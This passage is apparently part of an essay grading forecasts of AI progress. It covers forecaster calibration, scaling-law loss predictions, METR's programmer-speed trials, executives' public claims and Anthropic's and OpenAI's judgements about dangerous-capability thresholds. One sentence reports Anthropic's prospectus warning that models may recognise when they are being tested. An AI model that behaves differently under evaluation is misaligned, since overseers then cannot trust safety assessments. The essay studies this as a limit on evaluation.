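A forecaster's median can be far off even if she isn't overconfident. Suppose she expected AI revenue of $16 billion, with an 80% range from $8 billion to $35 billion. Her median was too low by almost half, but her range included the outcome. If her range had ended at $20 billion, she would also have been too sure. The virology comparison and the panel's results concern medians, so they show that people expected too little progress or expected it too late, but not whether their ranges were too narrow.

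Epoch AI checked how often the 80% ranges in the AI Digest survey contained the outcome, though fewer than half of those who answered each question gave a valid range. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, with shares from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-Bench Verified. This is very close to the 80% expected of calibrated forecasters, and far better than the results of the students and IT professionals whom McKenzie and colleagues tested. The OSWorld share may be slightly out of date, because Epoch AI later corrected the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%. For public concern the share was 73%, and for revenue only 58%.

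These results cover about 900 ranges but only seven outcomes, so the 58% share on one question is weak evidence of overconfidence, and the 81% share on five related benchmarks does not prove good calibration.

Steinhardt's comparison gives some evidence that forecasters' ranges in the 2022 tournament were too narrow. In mid-2023, before the 2024 outcomes were known, he compared the tournament's forecasts for 2024 with newer ones from Metaculus. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed a level that the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance of being exceeded. For the level that the AI experts had given a 5% chance, Metaculus gave 30%. The experts' medians were better, but Steinhardt thought the experts might also have been overconfident about extreme outcomes.

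Metaculus had a better record on numerical questions about AI than on the 64 yes/no questions described earlier. Across 88 settled questions, its pooled forecast had an average continuous ranked probability score of 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over all the allowed answers. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference, but the baseline is easy to beat, since few people think every answer is equally likely. An analyst at Metaculus noted that the pool had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst.

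Metaculus has a second forecast that gives more weight to users with better records and pushes the result towards the extremes. Its Brier score on the yes/no questions was 0.182, better than the first forecast's 0.207, but its score on numerical questions was slightly worse, at 0.103 compared with 0.096.

### Whether knowing about AI helped

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results. Their knowledge of the field may explain this, but experts in climate technology were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, and that made them less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may expect more from the technology they work on, which makes their forecasts more accurate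 when progress is fast.

Across all 38 settled questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. But many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving trends, which favour such rules, so the result doesn't mean that predicting no change would have worked for AI.

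In the laboratory trial, the virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the furthest from the results. The superforecasters' forecasts were the closest, although with only 17 virologists, chance could account for some of the gap. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the benchmark results slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

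Inside information can also be mistaken for expertise. One participant in the 2022 tournament wrote that he skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result months before the public did. If he had answered, his forecast would have made the group look better at forecasting than it was.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months since he published an article on AI timelines in March 2025. He judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He also found that he had forecast slower progress than occurred. Todd was grading himself, as Steinhardt did. But other people can check Steinhardt's scores because he had published probabilities for defined questions, while an author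 who reviews an old article has more freedom to choose which statements count as forecasts.

Even a good record on these questions doesn't show whose views on AI's dangers to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

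## Developers' forecasts of performance, productivity and dates

Developers have evidence that outside forecasters lack, including the results of their own small training runs. They use these results to forecast how a much larger model will perform before they pay to train it. These are the easiest of developers' forecasts to check, because each one is a number that can be compared with the result of the training run within weeks or months.

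### Predicting a large model from small ones

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its training loss is its average logarithmic score on those predictions, where lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.3.

Loss usually falls steadily as developers spend more computing power on training. They measure this compute in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. A scaling law is a formula for the fall, often of the form

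loss = floor + a / C^b,

where C is the compute, and researchers choose the floor, a and b to fit their small runs. The floor is above zero because even a perfect model couldn't know exactly what people will write next.

Suppose the floor is 1.7 and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remaining gap:

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 2.90 |
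| 100 | 2.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | 2.31 |

A researcher who has completed only the first three runs can fit the formula to them and forecast the results of the other two. The forecast relies on the pattern continuing, so the large run has to follow the same recipe as the small ones, with a fixed rule for adjusting the model's size and training settings.

OpenAI made a well-known forecast for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI extrapolated from smaller models, using a thousandth of the compute, to GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate instead of the plain score, and noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the average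 improved smoothly. It published the forecast and the result together, so outsiders had to trust its account of when it had made the forecast.

Preregistration, which means publishing the forecast before the result exists, removes that doubt. Marin, an open project that releases its models and training recipes, has done this at least twice. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one model in its Delphi series, reports that a preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest model in the series. The forecast used 300 times less compute than training that model. On the curve in the table, a 0.2% error in loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 8%.

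The second forecast was for a model with 129 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 and the actual loss was lower. A lower loss means a better model, but the forecast is scored by the size of its error, whether the loss was higher or lower than predicted.

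Neither account gives a range or a probability, so the results show how accurate the forecasts were but not whether the team knew how large an error to expect. If Marin gave an 80% range with each forecast, twenty varied runs would allow a rough test of its calibration. Even a long series of single-figure forecasts would help, because the sizes of past errors would show how wide the next range should be.

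Some forecasts of training loss come with ranges. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), the AI model Claude Opus 5 receives the first 20% of a training run and a description of the set-up, and forecasts the loss over the rest. In one example, its median forecasts missed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.58 without the description and 1.24 for assuming that the loss would stay where it was. All eight true values fell inside its 80% ranges. A calibrated forecaster would achieve this about 17% of the time if the eight values were independent, but they came from one run, so they are weak evidence of whether the ranges were the right width.

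### From loss to benchmark scores

Customers want to know whether a model can fix software or do mathematics, and they can't tell from its loss. Developers therefore also try to forecast benchmark scores, which is harder than forecasting loss.

Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, forecast scores directly from compute. If Q is the share of questions a model answers correctly, their formula is

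−ln Q = A / C^α,

where researchers fit A and α separately for each benchmark. Suppose a model gets 1% right and each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side. The next four models would get about 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. Progress starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again as the score approaches 100%. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale the scores so that guessing counts as zero.

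The researchers fitted the formula to their smaller runs and used it to forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Forecasting the loss first and then converting it into a score worked less well, because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

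An increase of 6.7 times is a much shorter extrapolation than Marin's 300 times. The researchers also tested the formula on runs they had set aside, instead of preregistering a forecast. That is a reasonable test, but people who already have the results can unintentionally choose a formula that fits them.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On only 18 of them (39%) did scores improve along a smooth, predictable line as the loss fell. On the other tasks, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to read or showed no trend.

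Results on the same task could also differ between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one set of models but improved steadily in another. The two teams had trained on some of the same text, but their setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On another test, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which training data looked better.

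The 39% figure depends on how Lourie and colleagues defined a predictable task. They counted a task as predictable if its scores fitted a straight line after a simple transformation, so a task with an S-shaped curve failed even though a formula like Apple's might have fitted it. Their data came from only two projects. The Apple team trained all its models in a consistent way, which probably made its scores easier to forecast. Both results suggest that a formula's success on one benchmark, with one training recipe, is limited evidence that it will work with others.

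Developers sometimes have too little data to fit any formula. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that most methods need either a family of models of several sizes or a broad set of models with scores above chance. A team trying out a new design may have neither.

### When small models score zero

The most serious gap concerns abilities that small models don't have at all. In the example above, a model that gets 1% of questions right could easily score zero on a test of a hundred questions. If every small model scores zero, developers can't tell from the results whether a model with ten times the compute will score 10% or zero again.

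van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, studied this problem with Marin's Delphi models. The largest scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A standard formula fitted to models with at most a thousandth of its compute gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of its compute only reduced the error to 12 points.

The researchers made the test easier by giving the models hints. In one version, the model sees a worked solution with some words blanked out. Without help, the Delphi models scored close to zero until they reached about a tenth of the largest one's compute. With half the words visible, even models with less than a ten-thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. The researchers then fitted one formula relating scores to both compute and the amount of help, and used it to forecast the large model's score with no help.

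In the most accurate version for these models, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each token the small model wrote. Its forecast was within 3 points of the true score, again using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

The large models already existed, so these weren't preregistered forecasts either. The main comparison also leaves out families in which even the largest model scored zero, on the ground that predicting zero there is trivial. But a forecaster who hasn't yet trained the large model can't know whether it will score zero, and predicting an ability that never appears would also be an error. van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that safety teams could use scaling laws to anticipate dangerous abilities. To do so, the teams would need the probability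 of the ability at each scale as well as a single best guess.

Marin handles low scores differently. It tracks the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, which can improve smoothly while the score is still at chance. It then uses results from other models to convert that probability into a score. The 13-point error came from the standard formula used for comparison, not from Marin's method.

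### Programmers' forecasts of their own speed

A good benchmark score doesn't show how much a system helps people at work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured this for METR in a randomized trial with sixteen experienced open-source programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers' forecasts are some of the best evidence on whether people can judge what AI does for their own work, though they are not forecasts by AI companies.

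The programmers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task. When they could, most used a code editor called Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

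For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results come out as follows:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased it by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. The outside experts were further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38%. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies, so their forecasts are the closest the study has to AI developers' forecasts about their own products. Everyone was forecasting the same effect in the same setting, so the trial counts as one large forecasting error that they all shared.

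The study had only sixteen programmers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. But a forecast of a 24% cut in time would have been badly wrong even if AI had made no difference. The programmers also timed themselves and knew when they were using AI, which could have biased the times. They believed AI was helping, though, so that bias would probably hide a slowdown.

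In the raw data, tasks took 34% longer with AI. Becker and colleagues reduced the figure to 19% because the tasks randomly assigned to AI looked slightly harder, judging by the programmers' forecasts. They also examined twenty possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the programmers knew their projects deeply, which left less for AI to add. Another was that its code was unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Screen recordings showed that when the programmers could use AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting it, waiting for it and checking its work.

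Forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so the programmers could tell long tasks from short ones. METR describes the forecasts as "broadly well-calibrated" on this point, but the study couldn't measure calibration in the sense that matters for probability forecasts, because the programmers gave single times without ranges. They misjudged the effect of AI, which they couldn't observe directly because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it. Some of them found working with AI less effortful, which they could easily have mistaken for working faster.

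METR offered the experts a bonus for accuracy, but the rule could reward them for forecasting something other than what they expected. The experts forecast the ratio of the time without AI to the time with AI, and most could earn $50 × (1 − (truth − forecast)²), with a minimum of zero. Suppose an expert saw equal chances that AI would make no difference, a ratio of 1, or make the work four times as fast, a ratio of 4. Forecasting her average, 2.5, would earn her nothing in either case, while forecasting 1 would earn her $50 half the time. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum makes the rule improper. This flaw can't explain the main finding, because the programmers, whom METR paid by the hour, were also too optimistic.

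### The follow-up trial

AI systems improved quickly after the trial, and METR began another in August 2025. In February 2026, METR (2026) published results for ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, original programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
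| Follow-up, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates point towards a speed-up, but both new intervals are also consistent with no effect. METR calls the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One programmer said he avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

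Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and adds 10% to the other six, so it saves her 14% of the total time. If she keeps the four that AI speeds up out of the study, the measured effect will be a 10% slowdown, even though METR has randomized every task she submitted.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long a single task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates probably understate the speedup, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

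An alternative is to ask programmers how much faster AI makes them. Some of METR's participants reported very large gains, but METR warns that such reports can be quite unreliable, as it found in its first trial. It still hopes that carefully chosen questions, along with studies of how people spend their time, could be useful. Until someone has checked such answers against measured times, an AI developer that asks its own staff how much AI speeds up their work is relying on the kind of estimate that failed in 2025.

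### Forecasts, targets and aspirations

Company leaders also make public claims about what AI will do by some date. To grade such a claim, readers need to know whether it is a forecast, a target or an aspiration. A forecast states what the speaker thinks will happen, ideally with a probability. A target is a result that a company is trying to achieve by a date, and an aspiration is a hope with no firm date or test. A company can sensibly set a target that it has only a 40% chance of meeting, because the attempt may still be worthwhile. Missing that target doesn't necessarily mean the company's judgement was poor.

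In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would soon be writing 90% of code. This was a forecast and not only a company goal, though Anthropic sells AI for programming and so had some influence over the outcome. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's outside scorecard of prominent claims, gives the deadline as 2025 and marks the forecast as missed.

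Whether the forecast came true depends on what "90% of code" means. It could refer to all the code in the world or only to code at companies that use AI heavily, and it could include lines that a person later rewrote. METR reported in early 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 4% of the changes that programmers saved on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. That figure covers only one product on one site, so it doesn't show whether the forecast was right. Even if AI's share were far above 90% at one company, it could be much lower everywhere else.

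By August 2026 AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its twelve claims, with one hit and four misses. Its verdicts depend heavily on who writes the scoring rule. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger tested whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and marked the claim as missed because the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That rise counts against Hinton's advice about training, but it doesn't settle whether software read scans better than radiologists, since hospitals could have hired more of them even if it did. The ledger's history for the claim also starts in June 2026, years after the deadline.

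The one hit was a bet by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A person can take such a bet at long odds while thinking the event unlikely. Recording the bet only as a hit leaves out the odds, which would help to measure calibration.

### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026. The plan also had a second date, which one press report presented as a flat prediction in its headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. The report's text described the company as "tracking toward" both dates, and OpenAI later called the intern a "goal". The intern date is best treated as a target, since OpenAI was building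 the system and could direct staff and computing power towards it.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

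Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at customer prices. For every day that a human worked, agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) notes that these figures measure how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Hours that an agent spends on a useless experiment also count toward the total.

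Success rates are more relevant, and OpenAI reports that they generally rose between January and July across tasks of several lengths. However, an AI system did the grading, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the definition, which allows human direction but sets no limit on it and no minimum success rate. A rule written in October 2025 could have required, for example, that the system complete 70% of fifty listed tasks with at most one intervention each. An outsider could then have checked the result, and might have agreed with OpenAI.

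OpenAI acknowledges some of these limits, calling its measurements preliminary and accepting that the pace of research probably won't rise as fast as the usage figures. It also says its findings match a broad impression among its staff that the tools are speeding up research. METR's first trial is a good reason to give that impression little weight by itself. The impression may still be right, though, and OpenAI's agents in 2026 were far more capable than the tools METR's programmers had used.

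OpenAI next aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Meeting that date would mainly show that the company can deliver what it plans. To judge how well OpenAI forecasts, readers would also need to know how likely the company had thought it was to succeed.

The same gap makes it impossible to calculate calibration from the ledger. Three of its four misses were claims by leaders of AI companies: Amodei's about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. If each man had been 90% sure and the claims were independent, the chance of all three failing was 1 in 1,000. If each had thought his claim 30% likely, the chance was about one in three, and three misses would be unremarkable.

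## Developers' judgements that a system is not yet dangerous

Developers make a prediction when they release a model and judge that it can't yet do some particular dangerous thing. This prediction is less visible than a company leader's forecast that AI will soon write 90% of code, where people can at least argue about the result afterwards.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that that policy's commitments took an "if-then" form, with stricter safeguards to follow if a model passed a certain level of ability. By March 2025, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, one threshold was the ability to help a modestly funded state programme develop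 chemical or biological weapons, and another was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Anthropic worries that if research is automated, its models might improve faster than its staff can make them safe.

The policy is voluntary. As TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* points out, Anthropic itself judges whether it is complying.

### What the judgement predicts

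A test shows what a model did on certain tasks, with certain instructions and tools, on the day of the test. The risk of releasing the model depends on what people manage to do with it over the following months. Programmers will write better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and check its own work, so a model that fails at a task in February may succeed in April without further training. A developer who says that a model is below a threshold is therefore partly forecasting that nobody will soon get much more out of it than its testers did.

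Anthropic has given investors two reasons to doubt a developer's judgement that a system is not yet dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the company's draft prospectus warned that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits how well anyone can assess their safety. The prospectus also warned that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, and that these may go unnoticed until after release.

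A judgement that a system is not yet dangerous is much easier to disprove than to prove. One convincing demonstration can show that a model is above a threshold, but no number of failed attempts can prove that it is below, because someone may later try a better method. A mistaken judgement may also go undetected if nobody finds the ability or whoever finds it doesn't report it. Whether a developer's record shows any mistakes therefore depends partly on how hard people have looked for them.

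### The Claude Opus 4.6 survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It treated AI research as an early indicator for the other fields, and argued that the model couldn't easily replace Anthropic's own entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule much out, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

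The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

This answer is nearly a probability forecast, because it specifies an event and a deadline, but it doesn't give a usable number. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. If the event didn't happen, the Brier score for that answer could be anything from 0 to almost 0.25. To assess a claim that the risk of catastrophe is very low, a reader mainly needs to know whether the chance is closer to 1% or 45%.

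Five of the sixteen participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and explained in the system card, the document it publishes about a model's tests, that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model "upon reflection". It added that it expected such assessments "to become substantially more ambiguous in the future", then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold.

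That was not quite accurate, because one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR's more careful version is that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and dropped this criticism from its updated review.

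Checking surprising answers is sensible because people misread survey questions, but Anthropic checked only the answers that made the model look capable. An employee who ticked "unlikely" because they had imagined a harder threshold than intended would not have been asked about it. Correcting only the errors that overstate capability biases the overall result toward lower capability, even if every correction is right. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

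The size of the effect depends on probabilities that the survey didn't collect. If the five had meant 60% and the other eleven 10%, the average would have been about 26%. If the five had then come down to 20%, the average would have fallen to about 13%. All sixteen would then be under 50%, but few people would call a 13% chance very low.

METR's smaller complaints were about wording that it thought might lead people to understate what the model could do. The survey's title included "ASL 4", Anthropic's next safety level, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The table containing the main question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

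### Why METR agreed anyway

METR doubted that staff could give calibrated answers to such questions, however neutral the wording. It cited its own trial, in which programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Anthropic's staff had a harder task than those programmers, because they had to judge what other people might do with a new model and tools that didn't exist yet. METR was especially sceptical about anyone who hadn't spent much time with the model.

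The programmers in the trial, however, overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, they would have overrated Opus 4.6, and the model would have been further from the threshold than they thought. The trial is a good reason to distrust the survey's precision, but no particular reason to think the survey made the model look safer than it was.

METR also found gaps in the argument around the survey. Anthropic had not explicitly argued that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in biology or computer security. And a model that can't fully replace researchers might still speed up their work enormously, for example if it ran every experiment and analysed every result while people only chose the direction.

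METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. Anthropic had privately shared more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but was not enough. METR's own tests also helped persuade it, as did months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field.

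Anthropic made its judgement in February, but METR didn't finish its review until late April, so some of the best evidence for the judgement didn't exist yet. A forecaster who is right for reasons she didn't have at the time should be trusted less next time than one who had good evidence for the same answer.

The three months were over by June, and the outcome appears to have been "no", since Anthropic was by then describing a stronger model as well below its human engineers. If so, the five employees' first answers were too high, and the follow-up moved them in the right direction. But all sixteen respondents were forecasting the same event, so the survey adds only one outcome to each respondent's record. Nobody gave a figure, so even that outcome can't be used to check whether they were calibrated.

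METR recommended that Anthropic add an option such as "<1% chance" or let people write any percentage, survey more staff, and report how long each of them had used the model. METR also wanted figures that might give earlier warning, such as how much Anthropic was spending on different parts of its research.

METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that Anthropic had reviewed the text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing, but it also had the right to veto publication. METR called the arrangement a pilot and said it wanted to limit Anthropic's role to redactions in future. A company with a veto could hide critical reviews, much as a forecaster can leave out her failures, but this review was critical and was still published. METR was also free throughout to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people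 could have noticed if no review had appeared.

### From "well below" to "uncertain"

Anthropic made similar judgements about its later models. In June 2026, it judged Mythos 5 well below its human engineers at AI research and said METR's testing was consistent with this. It was less sure about CB-2, its threshold for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. In September, it made the same two judgements about Mythos 5.1. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, which followed in November.

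| Model | AI research | New weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | "Well below" human engineers | Not over, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Mythos 5.1, September | "Well below" human researchers and engineers | Not over, held "with some uncertainty" |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Not over, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Not over |

Anthropic deserves credit for stating its doubts, and readers can see roughly which way its opinion about AI research moved between September and November, but not how far. Its estimate of the chance that the model was over the threshold might have risen from 1% to 5%, or from 10% to 40%. In the weapons column even the direction is unclear, because "a much less clear judgment" in June might express either more or less doubt than "some uncertainty" in September.

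### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's most striking statements about a threshold are in the filings for its first public sale of shares, in November 2026. The first public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October, and Anthropic amended it on 2 and 10 November.

In Zinner's description, a developer reaches the threshold when AI-assisted research doubles the speed at which AI capabilities improve. In the first amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, judging by its expectations of coming models. It said that none of its current models had crossed it and that it was still evaluating the data.

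In the same amendment, Anthropic admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration in its model development straight away and might fail to do so again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. This is about as close as a developer has come to reporting its own error on this subject. Nobody can score the error, because Anthropic had not published a probability that its pace was steady, but the admission suggests that the company's internal monitoring can lag behind events.

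Eight days after the first amendment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It was relying on its expectations of later models and on how fast its work was advancing in general, not on anything it had observed in current models. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), a Romanian report that draws on Gizmodo, adds that the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or anticipates.

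The word "anticipates" makes the announcement hard to score. If Anthropic only has to expect a doubling to meet the threshold, no later event can show that it was wrong to say the threshold was met. The announcement does contain a forecast that AI will double the pace of progress, but Anthropic gave no probability or date for it.

The rule makes sense for safety. If Anthropic waited until it had measured a doubling, its new safeguards would arrive after the acceleration they were meant for, and by its own account it has been slow to notice such changes before. In April, METR warned that progress might accelerate dramatically before AI could replace researchers. That criticism also looks stronger now, because in November Anthropic declared an acceleration threshold met while still judging that its newest model had not crossed it.

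The forecast may also help prevent what it predicts. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. If progress doesn't double, the forecast may have been wrong, or the delays may have prevented the doubling.

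Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify even the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date. It adds that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the October filing. It accepts that some delay probably did occur, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

Legal risk can distort a forecast too. A company selling shares has good reason to warn of anything that might go wrong, because investors can sue over a danger it left out. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) raises another suspicion, that a claim to be on the verge of self-improving AI also works as advertising. Both motives would encourage a company to write "soon" in its prospectus. Anthropic's commercial interest in releasing a product would encourage it to write "not yet" in the product's system card. None of this shows that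 Anthropic slanted either document, and the two would be expected to differ if they address different questions. But readers could judge this more easily if Anthropic had given the same probability for the same event in both.

### "Cannot rule out"

Developers sometimes decline to judge whether a system is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, because it might help a novice make a biological weapon. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company was not claiming to know the model was dangerous, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic could have relaxed the safeguards if further tests had shown they were unnecessary.

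OpenAI used nearly the same words on 7 August 2026, when it said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level.

Adding safeguards to a model that is probably harmless is sound when they cost little compared with the damage they might prevent. Suppose extra safeguards for a model cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the model turned out to be dangerous. They are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. A developer with a hundred such models, each with a 2% chance of being dangerous, should protect all of them and expect about ninety-eight to turn out harmless. Counting those ninety-eight as false alarms would make the developer look badly overcautious, even though it had judged every case correctly.

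People who read "cannot rule out" as a forecast learn only that the chance is higher than the developer is willing to ignore, not what that level is. OpenAI's August warning would have been equally true if OpenAI had decided in September that Astra was below the critical level, so the September announcement does not vindicate it. The warning's wording was consistent with a probability of 70%, which would have given a Brier score of 0.09, and with a probability of 10%, which would have given 0.81. OpenAI also made the September decision itself, so a probability stated in August would partly have been a forecast of its own decision.

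Kaplan's standard makes the Opus 4.6 survey look weaker. If a developer should apply safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger, it needs evidence that the danger is improbable before leaving them off. The survey can't provide that evidence, even if every respondent picks the most reassuring answer, because that answer only means "less than 50%".

### Probabilities from outside

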